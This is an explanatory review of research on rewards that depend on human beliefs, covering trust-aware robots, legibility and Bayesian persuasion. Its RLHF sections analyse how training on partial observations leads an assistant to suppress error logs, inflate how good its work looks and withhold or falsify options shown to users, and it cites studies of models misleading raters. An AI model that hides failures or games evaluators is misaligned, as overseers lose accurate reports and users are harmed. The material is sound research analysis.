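| Starting trust | What she does when she rejects advice | Task reward | Final trust |
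|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | The opposite | −798 → −801 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| 0.33 | The opposite | −768 → −833 | 0.22 → 0.35 |
| 0.33 | Uses her own judgement | −809 → −763 | 0.22 → 0.35 |

In the second row, the robot puts gaining trust ahead of the task, and the team loses 65 points. In the third, the robot is wrong about how she reacts, so its manipulation backfires, and the trust bonus improves the task reward. A trust bonus can therefore also protect against a bad model of the human.

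### A trust reward with a limit

A badly designed bonus can do more damage. If a robot earned something for every rise in trust and lost nothing for a fall, it could repeatedly disappoint its partner and win her back. *Potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, prevents this. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, such as 100 times the human's trust, and adds this to the reward at each step:

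γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the robot gains 10 when trust rises from 50 to 60 per cent and loses 10 when trust falls back to 50. The search robot's score had almost this form when it consisted only of the reduction in the human's weighted entropy.

The intermediate terms cancel over many steps, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total after N steps as γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). The first state is the same whatever the robot does. If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, discounting shrinks γᴺΦ(final state) to zero. Every policy's total then changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn reward, but that looping can't raise the total.

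A reward term that never changes the best policy can help a robot learn it faster, but can't make it more trustworthy. In a task with a fixed number of rounds, however, the final Φ term remains, so the robot has a reason to finish with high trust. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the usual remedy of setting Φ to zero in every final state.

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, keep the final term and limit its size. They prove that the task reward lost is at most

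γᴺ × (expected final Φ with the trust term − expected final Φ without it)

The designer chooses the largest acceptable loss, ε, and scales Φ so that this expression can't exceed it. In their application, Φ is proportional to α. Summed over the steps, the trust term then amounts to a constant plus ε times the share of the robot's advice that proves correct. The same proof would work for any bonus with a capped total. The potential form just makes the cap easy to calculate, because only the final trust matters.

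They tested this in simulation on the protective-gear mission, again with a contrary human. At the first site, the robot estimates the danger at 0.06, so the honest advice is not to wear the gear.

| ε | The robot's advice at the first site |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reversed once trust falls below about 50 per cent |
| 30 | Honest at somewhat lower levels of trust too |
| 300 | Honest in most cases |

The loss in task reward stayed within ε each time. Wearing the gear when there is no threat earns 44 less reward than going without it, so an ε of 30 allows a loss smaller than one such mistake, while an ε of 300 allows the loss from nearly seven. Making the robot honest with most distrustful partners therefore required accepting a large possible loss, although the actual loss could be smaller.

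### Reassuring someone who suspects the worst

Trust can also be low because a person doubts the robot's intentions. Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026), in *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, use the example of a cleaning robot in a home with a safe full of valuables. The owner fears that the robot's programmers have told it to steal the valuables. Saying that it means no harm is unlikely to help, so the robot has to show this by its actions.

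The planner starts by solving the problem of an imaginary thief, whose only reward is for doing what the owner fears. The thief's Q values show how useful each move would be for stealing. The robot can use them in two ways:

- **Early commitment:** the robot gets its normal reward only for moves after which theft is impossible, and a large penalty for any other move. It therefore goes to the room with the safe, shuts the door for good and then starts cleaning.
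- **Visible avoidance:** in every state, the robot prefers the move that would be least useful to a thief, provided that its overall task reward stays above a set minimum. It keeps away from the room and takes a longer route.

Early commitment took under 50 milliseconds to compute on the test grids, while visible avoidance took between 0.14 and 24.4 seconds. But early commitment works only if there is something like a door to close, and two of the four test environments had nothing like that.

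In the user study, 30 people each watched three robots. Two of them showed one behaviour each, and the third simply took an efficient route. Each person played a caretaker who had to protect a valuable item from a robot sent by a stranger and could stop the robot at any time.

| Average rating out of 7 | Efficient | Early commitment | Visible avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.57 |
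| Reliability | 5.37 | 4.90 | 5.73 |
| Seemed to want to harm the item | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| Seemed to hide its intentions | 2.20 | 2.30 | 1.60 |
| Overall trust | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| People who stopped the robot | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Visible avoidance did significantly better than both alternatives on predictability and on the two questions about intentions. It did significantly better than early commitment on reliability, but not better than the other alternative. The differences in overall trust were not significant.

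Early commitment probably did badly because the robot had to approach the valuable item before it could shut itself out. Until the door closes, a thief would make much the same moves. Rani and colleagues suggest that people stopped the robot because it approached the item. Neither method calculates the chance that the observer will step in, although a robot that she stops can't finish its task. A planner that did so might identify early commitment as risky when the door is close to the safe.

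### Merging in front of the same driver

A partner who meets the same robot every day can learn to exploit it. If a self-driving car always gives way when it tries to change lanes, drivers learn to speed up and block it. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* addressed this problem with robots that kept their influence over more than 25 encounters. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, object that such robots keep their influence by being unpredictable, which makes people trust them less.

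 BAIT keeps the basic model of *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) but adds a term for trust.

BAIT tracks φ, the driver's belief that the robot will give way, and its entropy H, which is 1 when she is completely unsure. Two penalties depend on this belief:

- influence penalty = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²
- trust penalty = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

If she is sure that the robot will give way, the influence penalty is 1 and the trust penalty is 0. If she has no idea whether it will, they are 0.05 and 0.925. Influence therefore mostly means hiding the robot's driving style, and trust mostly means making it legible. The planner rules out any manoeuvre whose task penalty, which includes the risk of a collision, is too high. It plans only five seconds ahead, so the belief penalties are a proxy for the effects on later encounters.

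The adaptive version uses the influence penalty if fewer than 60 per cent of the last five merges succeeded or if φ is above 0.7. Otherwise, it uses the trust penalty.

Simulated drivers advanced 1,958 units in total against the trust version and 1,534 against the influence version. A lower total means that they gave way more. A predictably assertive version did no better than the trust version, at 1,963. Mun and colleagues conclude that influence comes from unpredictability, but this result largely follows from how they programmed the simulated driver, which became cautious when unsure and aggressive when sure.

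The test with people is better evidence. Thirty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through 20 merges with each version. The adaptive robot held drivers back about as well as the influence version, and significantly better than the trust version. The median trust rating out of 7 was 5 for the trust version, 3 for the adaptive one and 2 for the influence one. The adaptive robot thus lost less trust than the influence version, but its rating was still below the middle of the scale.

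### Knowing when to speak

A cooperative robot may need to correct only the beliefs that would hinder its partner. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) describes a planner for a human and a robot who sort cubes into two boxes. Cubes from the main table must go in one box and cubes from a second table in the other. While the human fetches a white cube from the second table, the robot puts a red cube from the main table in box 1.

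The planner keeps a list of everything she might think has happened. While she is away, the red cube could be on the table, in the robot's hand or in either box. When she returns, she can see that it is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, which leaves the two boxes. What the robot does next depends on what else she can see:

- If the boxes are transparent, she sees the red cube, and the robot says nothing.
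- If the boxes are opaque, she doesn't know where to put the white cube. She may ask, and the robot answers. If she just waits, the robot tells her that box 2 is empty.
- If there is also a yellow cube on the main table, the robot can keep it until she returns and then put it in box 1 in front of her. Since both cubes must go in the same box, she can work out where the red one is.

The planner allows her to act only if her action can be carried out in every situation she considers possible. It therefore sends a message only when a missing or false belief would affect the task. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) had already limited messages to differences in belief that matter for the task. The newer planner also represents her uncertainty, so it can wait for a question or delay an action until she is there to see it.

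Planning this carefully is slow. The table shows the results for the cube problems. "Robot actions" is the maximum number of actions the robot can take while she is away.

| Cubes | Boxes | Robot actions | Message needed | Most situations she might consider possible | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Transparent | 2 | No | 4 | 9 seconds |
| 2 | Opaque | 2 | Yes | 4 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | Transparent | 2 | No | 7 | 10 minutes |
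| 3 | Opaque | 2 | Yes | 7 | 16 minutes |
| 3 | Transparent | 4 | No | 14 | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | Opaque | 4 | Yes | 14 | 3.5 hours |

In three cooking problems, the human can't see whether the robot has washed or seasoned the vegetables. All three needed messages from the robot, and planning took between 38 seconds and 9 minutes. The robot plans before the task starts, so its partner doesn't have to wait partway through. But planning time grows exponentially with the number of actions the robot can take unseen, and Shekhar and colleagues recommend the method only for short tasks done face to face. They tested whether it could find suitable plans, but not whether people found the robot's messages well timed.

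## Systems trained on ratings from people who see only part

A robot's reward can depend on a human's beliefs even if no designer built that in. In an early experiment, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by watching videos of its attempts and giving feedback. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people believed it was grasping it and gave positive feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites this as one of several cases where people rewarded what they believed had happened.

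The training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which companies also use for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot that searches the web or runs commands does much of its work where the person rating it can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what a system learns from RLHF in this situation.

### The reward that training infers

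In a simple form of RLHF, the observer is an evaluator who compares two *trajectories* and picks the one she prefers. A trajectory τ is the full sequence of states that the system went through. Its *return* G(τ) is its total reward by her standards, which the training software has to infer. The usual assumption is that she chooses by a softmax rule:

P(she prefers τ to τ′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G(τ) − G(τ′))))

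With β = 1, she picks a trajectory worth 2 more than the alternative about 88 per cent of the time. The software reverses this calculation and infers the difference in return from how often she prefers τ. With enough comparisons, it can recover every return except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

Suppose she sees only some observations o, such as a log file. She forms a belief B(τ | o) about which trajectory produced them, and compares the average returns under her beliefs. Lang and colleagues put these beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each set of observations she might see and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying B by the list of true returns gives the return she expects for each set of observations.

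Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it credits her choice to the actual trajectory. If a trajectory always produces the same observations O(τ), the software learns this return, again up to a constant:

G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) × G(τ′), summed over all trajectories τ′

Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) its average observed return. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, a policy is optimal under RLHF if it maximizes J_obs. Training therefore favours the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

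G_obs is a belief-dependent reward, computed from the evaluator's belief about the whole trajectory. The robots in earlier sections needed an observer model to calculate such a reward, but here her choices supply it. The result also applies to direct preference optimization, a common alternative to RLHF that learns from the same kind of comparison.

J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the trajectories and updates by Bayes' rule, because her overestimates and underestimates then cancel out on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

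### A hidden error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10, and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which keeps a failed installation out of the log. A hidden failure subtracts a further r because the user dislikes having information hidden from her.

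The evaluator sees only the log. If it shows the drivers but not CUDA, either the assistant stopped, for a return of 1, or it hid a failure, for a return of −4 − r. If r is 1, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and she considers the two explanations equally likely, then she expects a return of (1 − 5)/2 = −2 from such a log, compared with −4 from a visible failure.

| After installing the drivers | Average true return | Average observed return |
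|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide errors, although the user would be better off seeing them. This happens whenever the evaluator puts the probability that a silent log hides a failure below 5/(5 + r), which is 83 per cent here. If she disliked hidden failures more, with an r of 5, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

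Once the assistant has learned this policy, a silent log always means a failure. An evaluator who knew that would value a silent log at −5 and would correctly value hiding errors at 3. The deception works because the evaluator's beliefs about the assistant become outdated as it trains.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For any trajectory, the *overestimation error* E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Averaging these over the trajectories that a policy produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Lang and colleagues then define two ways in which a policy π can go wrong relative to a reference policy π_ref:

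- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The evaluator overestimates π by more, and π looks better to her.
- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underestimates π by less, but π is actually worse.

They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser learns more about the work, but the two have no time left to plan what comes next.

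The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If a policy π* is truly optimal but doesn't maximize J_obs, and a policy π_obs maximizes J_obs but isn't truly optimal, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any trajectory, so E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J. Writing this for both policies and subtracting gives:

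[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)]

Both brackets on the right are positive by assumption, so at least one on the left must be positive. If the evaluator overestimates π_obs by more than π*, that is deceptive inflation. If she underestimates π_obs by less than π*, that is overjustification. In the CUDA example, the left side is 1.5 + 0 and the right side is 1 + 0.5, so the failure is purely deceptive inflation.

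The paper's appendix restates the theorem without requiring that π* score lower than the other policy on J_obs, but the proof needs this condition. If both policies looked equally good, the evaluator could overestimate the worse one without it counting as deceptive inflation, which requires that policy to look strictly better.

A worse policy can look better only because of the evaluator's errors, and the theorem does little more than sort those errors into two types. It doesn't show how often RLHF goes wrong or how much damage results.

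### Why suspicion isn't a cure

A more suspicious evaluator would stop the assistant from hiding errors in the example above, but she can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The best policy is then to stop after the drivers, which returns 1, because trying to install CUDA with error logging on returns −2.5 on average. But if the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure, stopping looks worth −4.4 to her. RLHF then trains the assistant to try the installation with error logging on, which usually fails but shows her that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

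This is called overjustification. A more trusting evaluator wouldn't help, because RLHF would then train the assistant to try the installation and hide the errors. Lang and colleagues show that if the installation's chance of success is above zero but below one in three, RLHF doesn't lead to the right policy, however suspicious the evaluator is.

In their other main example, an assistant installs software and the log records only failures by default. The assistant has installed Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A "verbose" setting also records success, but the user finds the extra output annoying. Compared with stopping after Python, installing NumPy successfully is worth 5 more with the default setting and 4 more with the verbose one, while a failure is worth 1 less with either. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, installing NumPy with the default setting is best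 and gains 2 on average.

If the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a silent log means success, doing nothing looks worth 4.5 to her, and RLHF trains the assistant to skip NumPy. If she is only 10 per cent sure, RLHF trains the assistant to use the verbose setting. The trained behaviour changes at 30 per cent.

Lang and colleagues classify skipping NumPy as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It counts as overjustification because the human observer slightly underestimates a quiet installation, by 0.25 on average, and skipping NumPy removes that error. Their definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, since the assistant isn't justifying anything here.

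Sometimes RLHF won't select the best action, whichever view the evaluator prefers. Imagine three actions, a, b and c, of which c is best. Action c usually produces a result that looks the same as b's, but occasionally it produces a's result instead. The evaluator will rate b highest if she prefers the view shared by b and c, and a highest if she prefers the view from a, because each produces its view every time.

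### Tests with simulated evaluators and language models

Lang and colleagues tested the CUDA and NumPy examples with a simulated evaluator. They fitted a reward to her choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories and computed the best policy for that reward. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four settings described above. The researchers also varied the evaluator's suspicion and her dislike of hidden failures or verbose output. The CUDA assistant switched behaviour exactly where the formula predicted, and the NumPy assistant did too, with four exceptions.

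Studies of real language models have found similar results. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which a model misled people with limited time or expertise to check its answers and programs into thinking it had done better than it had. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training small language models only on the success of their answers raised their use of a forbidden source of answers from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. In a role-playing test, however, the same kind of training reduced deception in two of the three models.

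Ratings can mislead even when the evaluator sees everything the system did. *RLHS* (2025) addresses cases where people mispredict what will happen after they act on a system's advice.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If the training software were given the belief matrix, it could attribute each rating to what the evaluator thought she was rating. Lang and colleagues tried this in the same four settings, and training produced the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, the CUDA example with even odds, the assistant still hid errors.

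It failed because some *ambiguity* remained about what the evaluator wants. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If she considers the two equally likely when she sees that log, the software can add 100 to the value of success with suppression and subtract 100 from the value of success without it, and neither the average value nor any choice she would make will change. An assistant trained on these values would suppress errors to gain the extra 100.

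Lang and colleagues prove exactly which mistakes of this kind are possible. Apart from a constant, the software's return function can differ from the true one only by a function G′ that meets two conditions:

- G′ is the total of some reward on individual states.
- G′ averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever she observes.

In the paper's notation, G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ turns a reward on states into a return on trajectories. If this intersection contains only zero, the human observer's choices determine the true return up to a constant.

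The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though a silent log can mean either a quiet success or no attempt. The software can work out the value of a quiet success in three steps:

1. The assistant can fail visibly at installing NumPy before it has installed Python. Comparing this with doing nothing at all shows that a failure loses 1.
2. A failure after installing Python is also visible. Adding back the 1 gives the value of installing Python and stopping.
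3. The silent log looks worth 4.5 more than stopping, and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that it means success. A quiet success must therefore be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 more than stopping.

Ambiguity doesn't always lead to a bad policy. There is also ambiguity in the CUDA setting with a one-in-ten chance of success, but the software found the best policy anyway, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. In another of their examples, though, some return functions that fit the evaluator's choices lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return.

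The matrix is the main practical obstacle. It needs an entry for every combination of observations and trajectory, and beliefs can differ between evaluators. People don't form beliefs about complete trajectories in a complex environment anyway. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings with some expensive ones from evaluators who see everything, or letting evaluators question the system about what it did.

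Their model also leaves out a system's own reports. The evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the world, so the model doesn't cover an assistant that manages her savings and falsely tells her they are growing.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré replace beliefs about trajectories with beliefs about *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. The true return is the sum over all features of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. Her rating is the same sum, but it uses the strengths she believes the features have.

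Suppose a person rates valid code and never notices when it has a vulnerability. Her ratings then contain no information about how much she dislikes vulnerabilities, so a return function that rewards them would fit her ratings perfectly.

Suppose she also rates another piece of valid code and does spot a vulnerability in it. If she gives this code −7 and gave the earlier code 3, a vulnerability is worth −10 to her. Software that takes into account that she missed the vulnerability in the earlier code can correct that code's value to −7 as well, so her mistake does no harm.

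Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity about the return. One sufficient condition is that every trajectory's true features are a weighted sum of the feature combinations the human observer believes she has seen.

### Covering the true belief model

The features a particular evaluator uses are probably unknown, but Lang and Forré show that the software can sometimes recover the correct return with a different set. One belief model *covers* another if, for any values the evaluator might hold, the first model can reproduce both the true return of every trajectory and her rating of every observation. If a model covers the true one and is complete, any values in it that fit her ratings give the correct return.

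Their example is a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below, so she can tell left from right but not up from down. She wants the hand to press the button, and she cares only about their relative position, not the orientation of the scene.

The software could treat all 16 arrangements of hand and button as separate features. This covers her model but isn't complete, because the software could add 1 to the value of pressing in one arrangement and subtract 1 in its vertical mirror image, and the two changes would cancel in everything she sees. If the software also requires rotated and mirrored arrangements to have the same value, the ambiguity disappears and it can find the correct return without using her features.

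For real systems, Lang and Forré propose building the features from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They prove that a model covers the evaluator's model if the same linear function translates its features into hers, both for what happened and for what she believes happened. Some interpretability research has found linear maps from language models' internal activity to concepts that people understand, which makes such a function plausible.

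The proposal is preliminary, and Lang and Forré didn't test it. Checking directly that a model covers the evaluator's requires knowing her features, which covering was supposed to make unnecessary. A richer set of features is more likely to cover hers, but it generally needs more varied ratings to be complete. The main theory also assumes that she can score every observation exactly, whereas RLHF usually relies on comparisons.

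### An assistant that shares the human's goals

In RLHF, the assistant hides errors because it is rewarded for the human's ratings. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) asks whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever hide anything. In an *assistance game*, the human and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. In the paper's version, each may also see things that the other can't.

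Such an assistant can have good reason to reveal errors when a false belief would lead the human to a bad decision, because it shares the loss. Suppose it tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment averages −0.5, so she doesn't run it and both get 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success, and both average 0.5. The assistant therefore turns logging on.

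But the assistant may still withhold observations. Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but give the human strictly more information. "Strictly more" means that someone who saw the fuller observation could reproduce the poorer one, but not the other way round.

In one example, a human asks an assistant for a list of CUDA versions and picks one to install. Only some are compatible with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If one of four available versions is compatible, she has a one-in-four chance of picking it from the full list, but she is certain to pick it if the assistant removes the other three. Every optimal strategy in this game involves hiding versions.

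If she knows that the assistant has shortened the list, the short list is more informative than the full one, because it shows which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, assuming that she knows the policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere in this sense.

They also prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything from a human who plays optimally if it has no information that she lacks, or if it can tell her everything it knows. But real messages take time to read, and she may misunderstand them.

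Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though she may be less certain. The assumption that she knows the policy is much the same as the one that made J_obs equal to J in RLHF, and it is just as demanding here.

The assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers, neither of which is designed for graphics processors. She cares a lot about whether a computer has them, but the assistant doesn't know whether she prefers computers with or without them, and it will later have to choose for her. If she picks the better of the two, the assistant learns only about a minor preference between processor brands. It can learn more by making one of the computers look like a graphics machine. Unlike the shortened list, this gives her false information.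 The assistant wouldn't need to do this if she could tell it her preference.

Human error provides another reason. In one example, the human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. From a long manual page, she would learn which setting is better and by how much. From a short summary, she would learn only which is better. If she chooses by the softmax rule with β = 1, she averages about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. Under this rule she makes more mistakes when she knows the difference in value is small, and with the summary she can't tell when it is. The gain is small and depends on this model of error, since a person who always picked the better setting would average 4 with either page.

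Emmons and colleagues then simulated a human choosing among five products. Each product has one quality that only the human can see and another that the assistant may be able to see, and the assistant can hide products from her. If she chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four of the five, which makes the choice for her. If she chooses more carefully, the assistant should hide fewer, because hiding products keeps her from using what only she knows. An assistant with no information of its own did worse with each extra product it hid, while assistants that knew more gained more from hiding products.

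These results make it harder to judge an assistant by whether it hides things, since it may hide them for the human's benefit. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override them.

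## How the belief rewards compare and conflict

The examples so far involve mazes, crosswalks, disaster sites and log files, so differences in how the robots and assistants behave could come from the task as much as from the reward. The small world below, which is not from any of the papers, keeps the task the same and changes only the reward.

A passage is blocked. The robot knows this, and a human observer gives "blocked" a probability of 0.9. The robot can show her the blockage, which raises her belief to 1. It can stay silent, which leaves her belief at 0.9. Or it can set off as if the passage were open, which lowers her belief to 0.05. Here are the scores under five rewards, with the best option for each in bold:

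| Reward | Show the truth | Stay silent | Act as if open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: her belief in the true state | **1** | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Certainty: minus entropy, in bits | **0** | −0.47 | −0.29 |
| Change: the shifts in both her probabilities, added up | 0.2 | 0 | **1.7** |
| Her belief in "open" | 0 | 0.1 | **0.95** |
| Obscurity: entropy, in bits | 0 | **0.47** | 0.29 |

All five belief rewards closely resemble ideas from earlier sections. Legibility rewards the observer's accuracy about the robot's goal. The search robot was rewarded for the observer's certainty, and the map robot for changing her beliefs. Rewarding her belief in "open" rewards simulation of a false state, while rewarding obscurity rewards dissimulation, or hiding the true state.

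The accuracy and certainty rewards both favour showing the truth, but they differ on the other two options. Entropy measures only how sure the observer is, so being 95 per cent sure of something false scores better than being 90 per cent sure of something true. If the penalty for showing the blockage is over 0.29 higher than the penalty for pretending, the certainty reward favours pretending.

Rewarding certainty also discourages the robot from correcting the observer's false beliefs. Suppose the robot has already misled her, and the only evidence it can now offer would raise her belief in "blocked" from 0.05 to 0.5. Her accuracy would improve tenfold, but her entropy would rise from 0.29 to 1 bit, so the robot would lose reward by offering the evidence.

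The change reward is even worse if the robot can act twice. Misleading the observer and then showing her the blockage earns 1.7 + 1.9 = 3.6, which is 18 times the reward for showing it to her straight away.

Silence scores highest under the obscurity reward only because none of the three options leaves the observer at even odds. A weak hint that the passage was open could leave her there, and would score 1. A robot with this reward therefore has a reason to argue against a correct belief.

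### Why misleading needs a wrong model

When the robot acts as if the passage were open, the observer's odds that it is blocked go from 9 to 1 in favour to 19 to 1 against. Under Bayes' rule, she would update this much only if she thought a robot was 171 times as likely to act this way at an open passage as at a blocked one. A robot rewarded for misleading her acts this way at every blocked passage, so her model of the robot is badly wrong.

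Some such error is unavoidable if the robot is to mislead her on average. Let p be her initial belief in the true state θ. Let P(o | θ) be the probability of observation o in that state, and P(o) its overall probability by her reckoning. Bayes' rule multiplies her belief in θ by r(o) = P(o | θ) / P(o). If her model is right, o really does occur with probability P(o | θ), so:

average new belief in θ = Σₒ P(o | θ) × p × r(o) = p × Σₒ P(o) r(o)²

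≥ p × (Σₒ P(o) r(o))² = p × (Σₒ P(o | θ))² = p

The second line uses the fact that the average of a square is at least the square of the average. So her belief in the truth cannot fall on average.

For example, suppose the robot always drives at an open passage and drives at a blocked one half the time, and the observer knows this. The passage is blocked. If the robot drives at it, her belief that it is blocked falls from 0.9 to 0.82. If the robot doesn't, her belief rises to 1. The two actions are equally likely, so her belief averages 0.91, slightly above where it started. To lower her belief to 0.05, the robot would have to drive at only one in 171 blocked passages, and she would become certain of the truth at the other 170.

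The result holds only on average, so one unlucky observation can still mislead her. It also covers only her belief in the true state. If the possible goals are A, B and C, and A is the true one, a robot that rules out C can raise her belief in B as well as in A. A wrong model doesn't have to do harm, since a legible robot exploits the same kind of error when it exaggerates its path to tell her something true.

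This explains why deception in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* gradually lost its effect as the observer learned, and why the assistant that hid error messages depended on an evaluator whose beliefs about it were out of date.

### Influence over someone who isn't fooled

A correct model protects the observer's beliefs but may not protect her decisions. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard demonstration, from economics, in which a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both put the probability of guilt at 0.3, so without evidence the judge acquits. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

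The prosecutor's best investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. After a "guilty" report, the judge's belief in guilt is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

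Her belief in the truth still rises on average, as the proof requires, from 0.3 to 0.5 for a guilty defendant and from 0.7 to about 0.79 for an innocent one. Yet she reaches the right verdict 70 per cent of the time, as often as if she had acquitted everybody, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the best strategy depends on the shape of the sender's payoff, plotted against the receiver's belief. If the curve is convex (bending upwards), the sender should reveal everything. If it is concave, the sender should reveal nothing. This rule applies directly to the blocked passage, provided that the robot fixes its policy before it finds out whether the passage is blocked and that the observer knows the policy:

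- Accuracy, certainty and change are all convex, at least for a single message, so the robot should reveal the truth.
- Obscurity is concave, so the robot should reveal nothing.
- Her belief in "open" is a straight line. Every policy gives the same average, 0.1, so the robot has nothing to gain by influencing her.

None of the five rewards favours misleading an observer who understands the robot. The change reward looked dangerous in the first table because the observer there took the robot's act at face value.

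The condition that the robot fixes its policy first is strong. Kamenica and Gentzkow call it commitment, and defend it with cases such as clinical trials, which researchers must register before they enrol any patients. A robot that decides what to do after seeing the blockage is not committed. However, Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender without commitment can never gain more than a sender with it. A robot rewarded for her belief in "open" therefore gains nothing on average, with or without commitment, as long as she knows how it behaves.

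That last condition is standard in this literature. Little's (2023) overview of formal models of persuasion considers only targets who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule. Most of the robot planners instead model an observer who is unaware that the robot is acting for her benefit. Real people are presumably somewhere in between, and neither literature covers that case well.

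### When legibility, explicability and predictability agree

Legibility, explicability and predictability concern the robot itself rather than a fact about the world, such as the state of a passage. Researchers first defined them under incompatible assumptions. Work on legibility assumed that the observer considered several possible goals for the robot and was sure that one of them was right, while work on explicability assumed that she had a single expectation, which might be wrong.

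Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, put all three into one framework. Their observer considers several models of the robot, plus a catch-all called M₀, which means "something I haven't thought of". M₀ gives every possible behaviour the same small probability, like the random type in the maze, and she initially considers it unlikely. The robot's penalty is a weighted sum over steps:

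Σᵢ αᵢ × (1 − Pᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the weight on step i, and Pᵢ is a probability that she holds after seeing that step. The measures differ only in what Pᵢ refers to:

- **Explicability:** any of her models except M₀.
- **Legibility:** the models that have the robot's true goal.
- **Predictability:** the path the robot will actually take from here on.

The models with the true goal are among the models other than M₀, so the legibility probability can never exceed the explicability probability. A path that convinces the observer of the true goal is therefore also explicable. But an explicable path may not be legible, because she may be sure that the robot has some sensible goal without knowing which.

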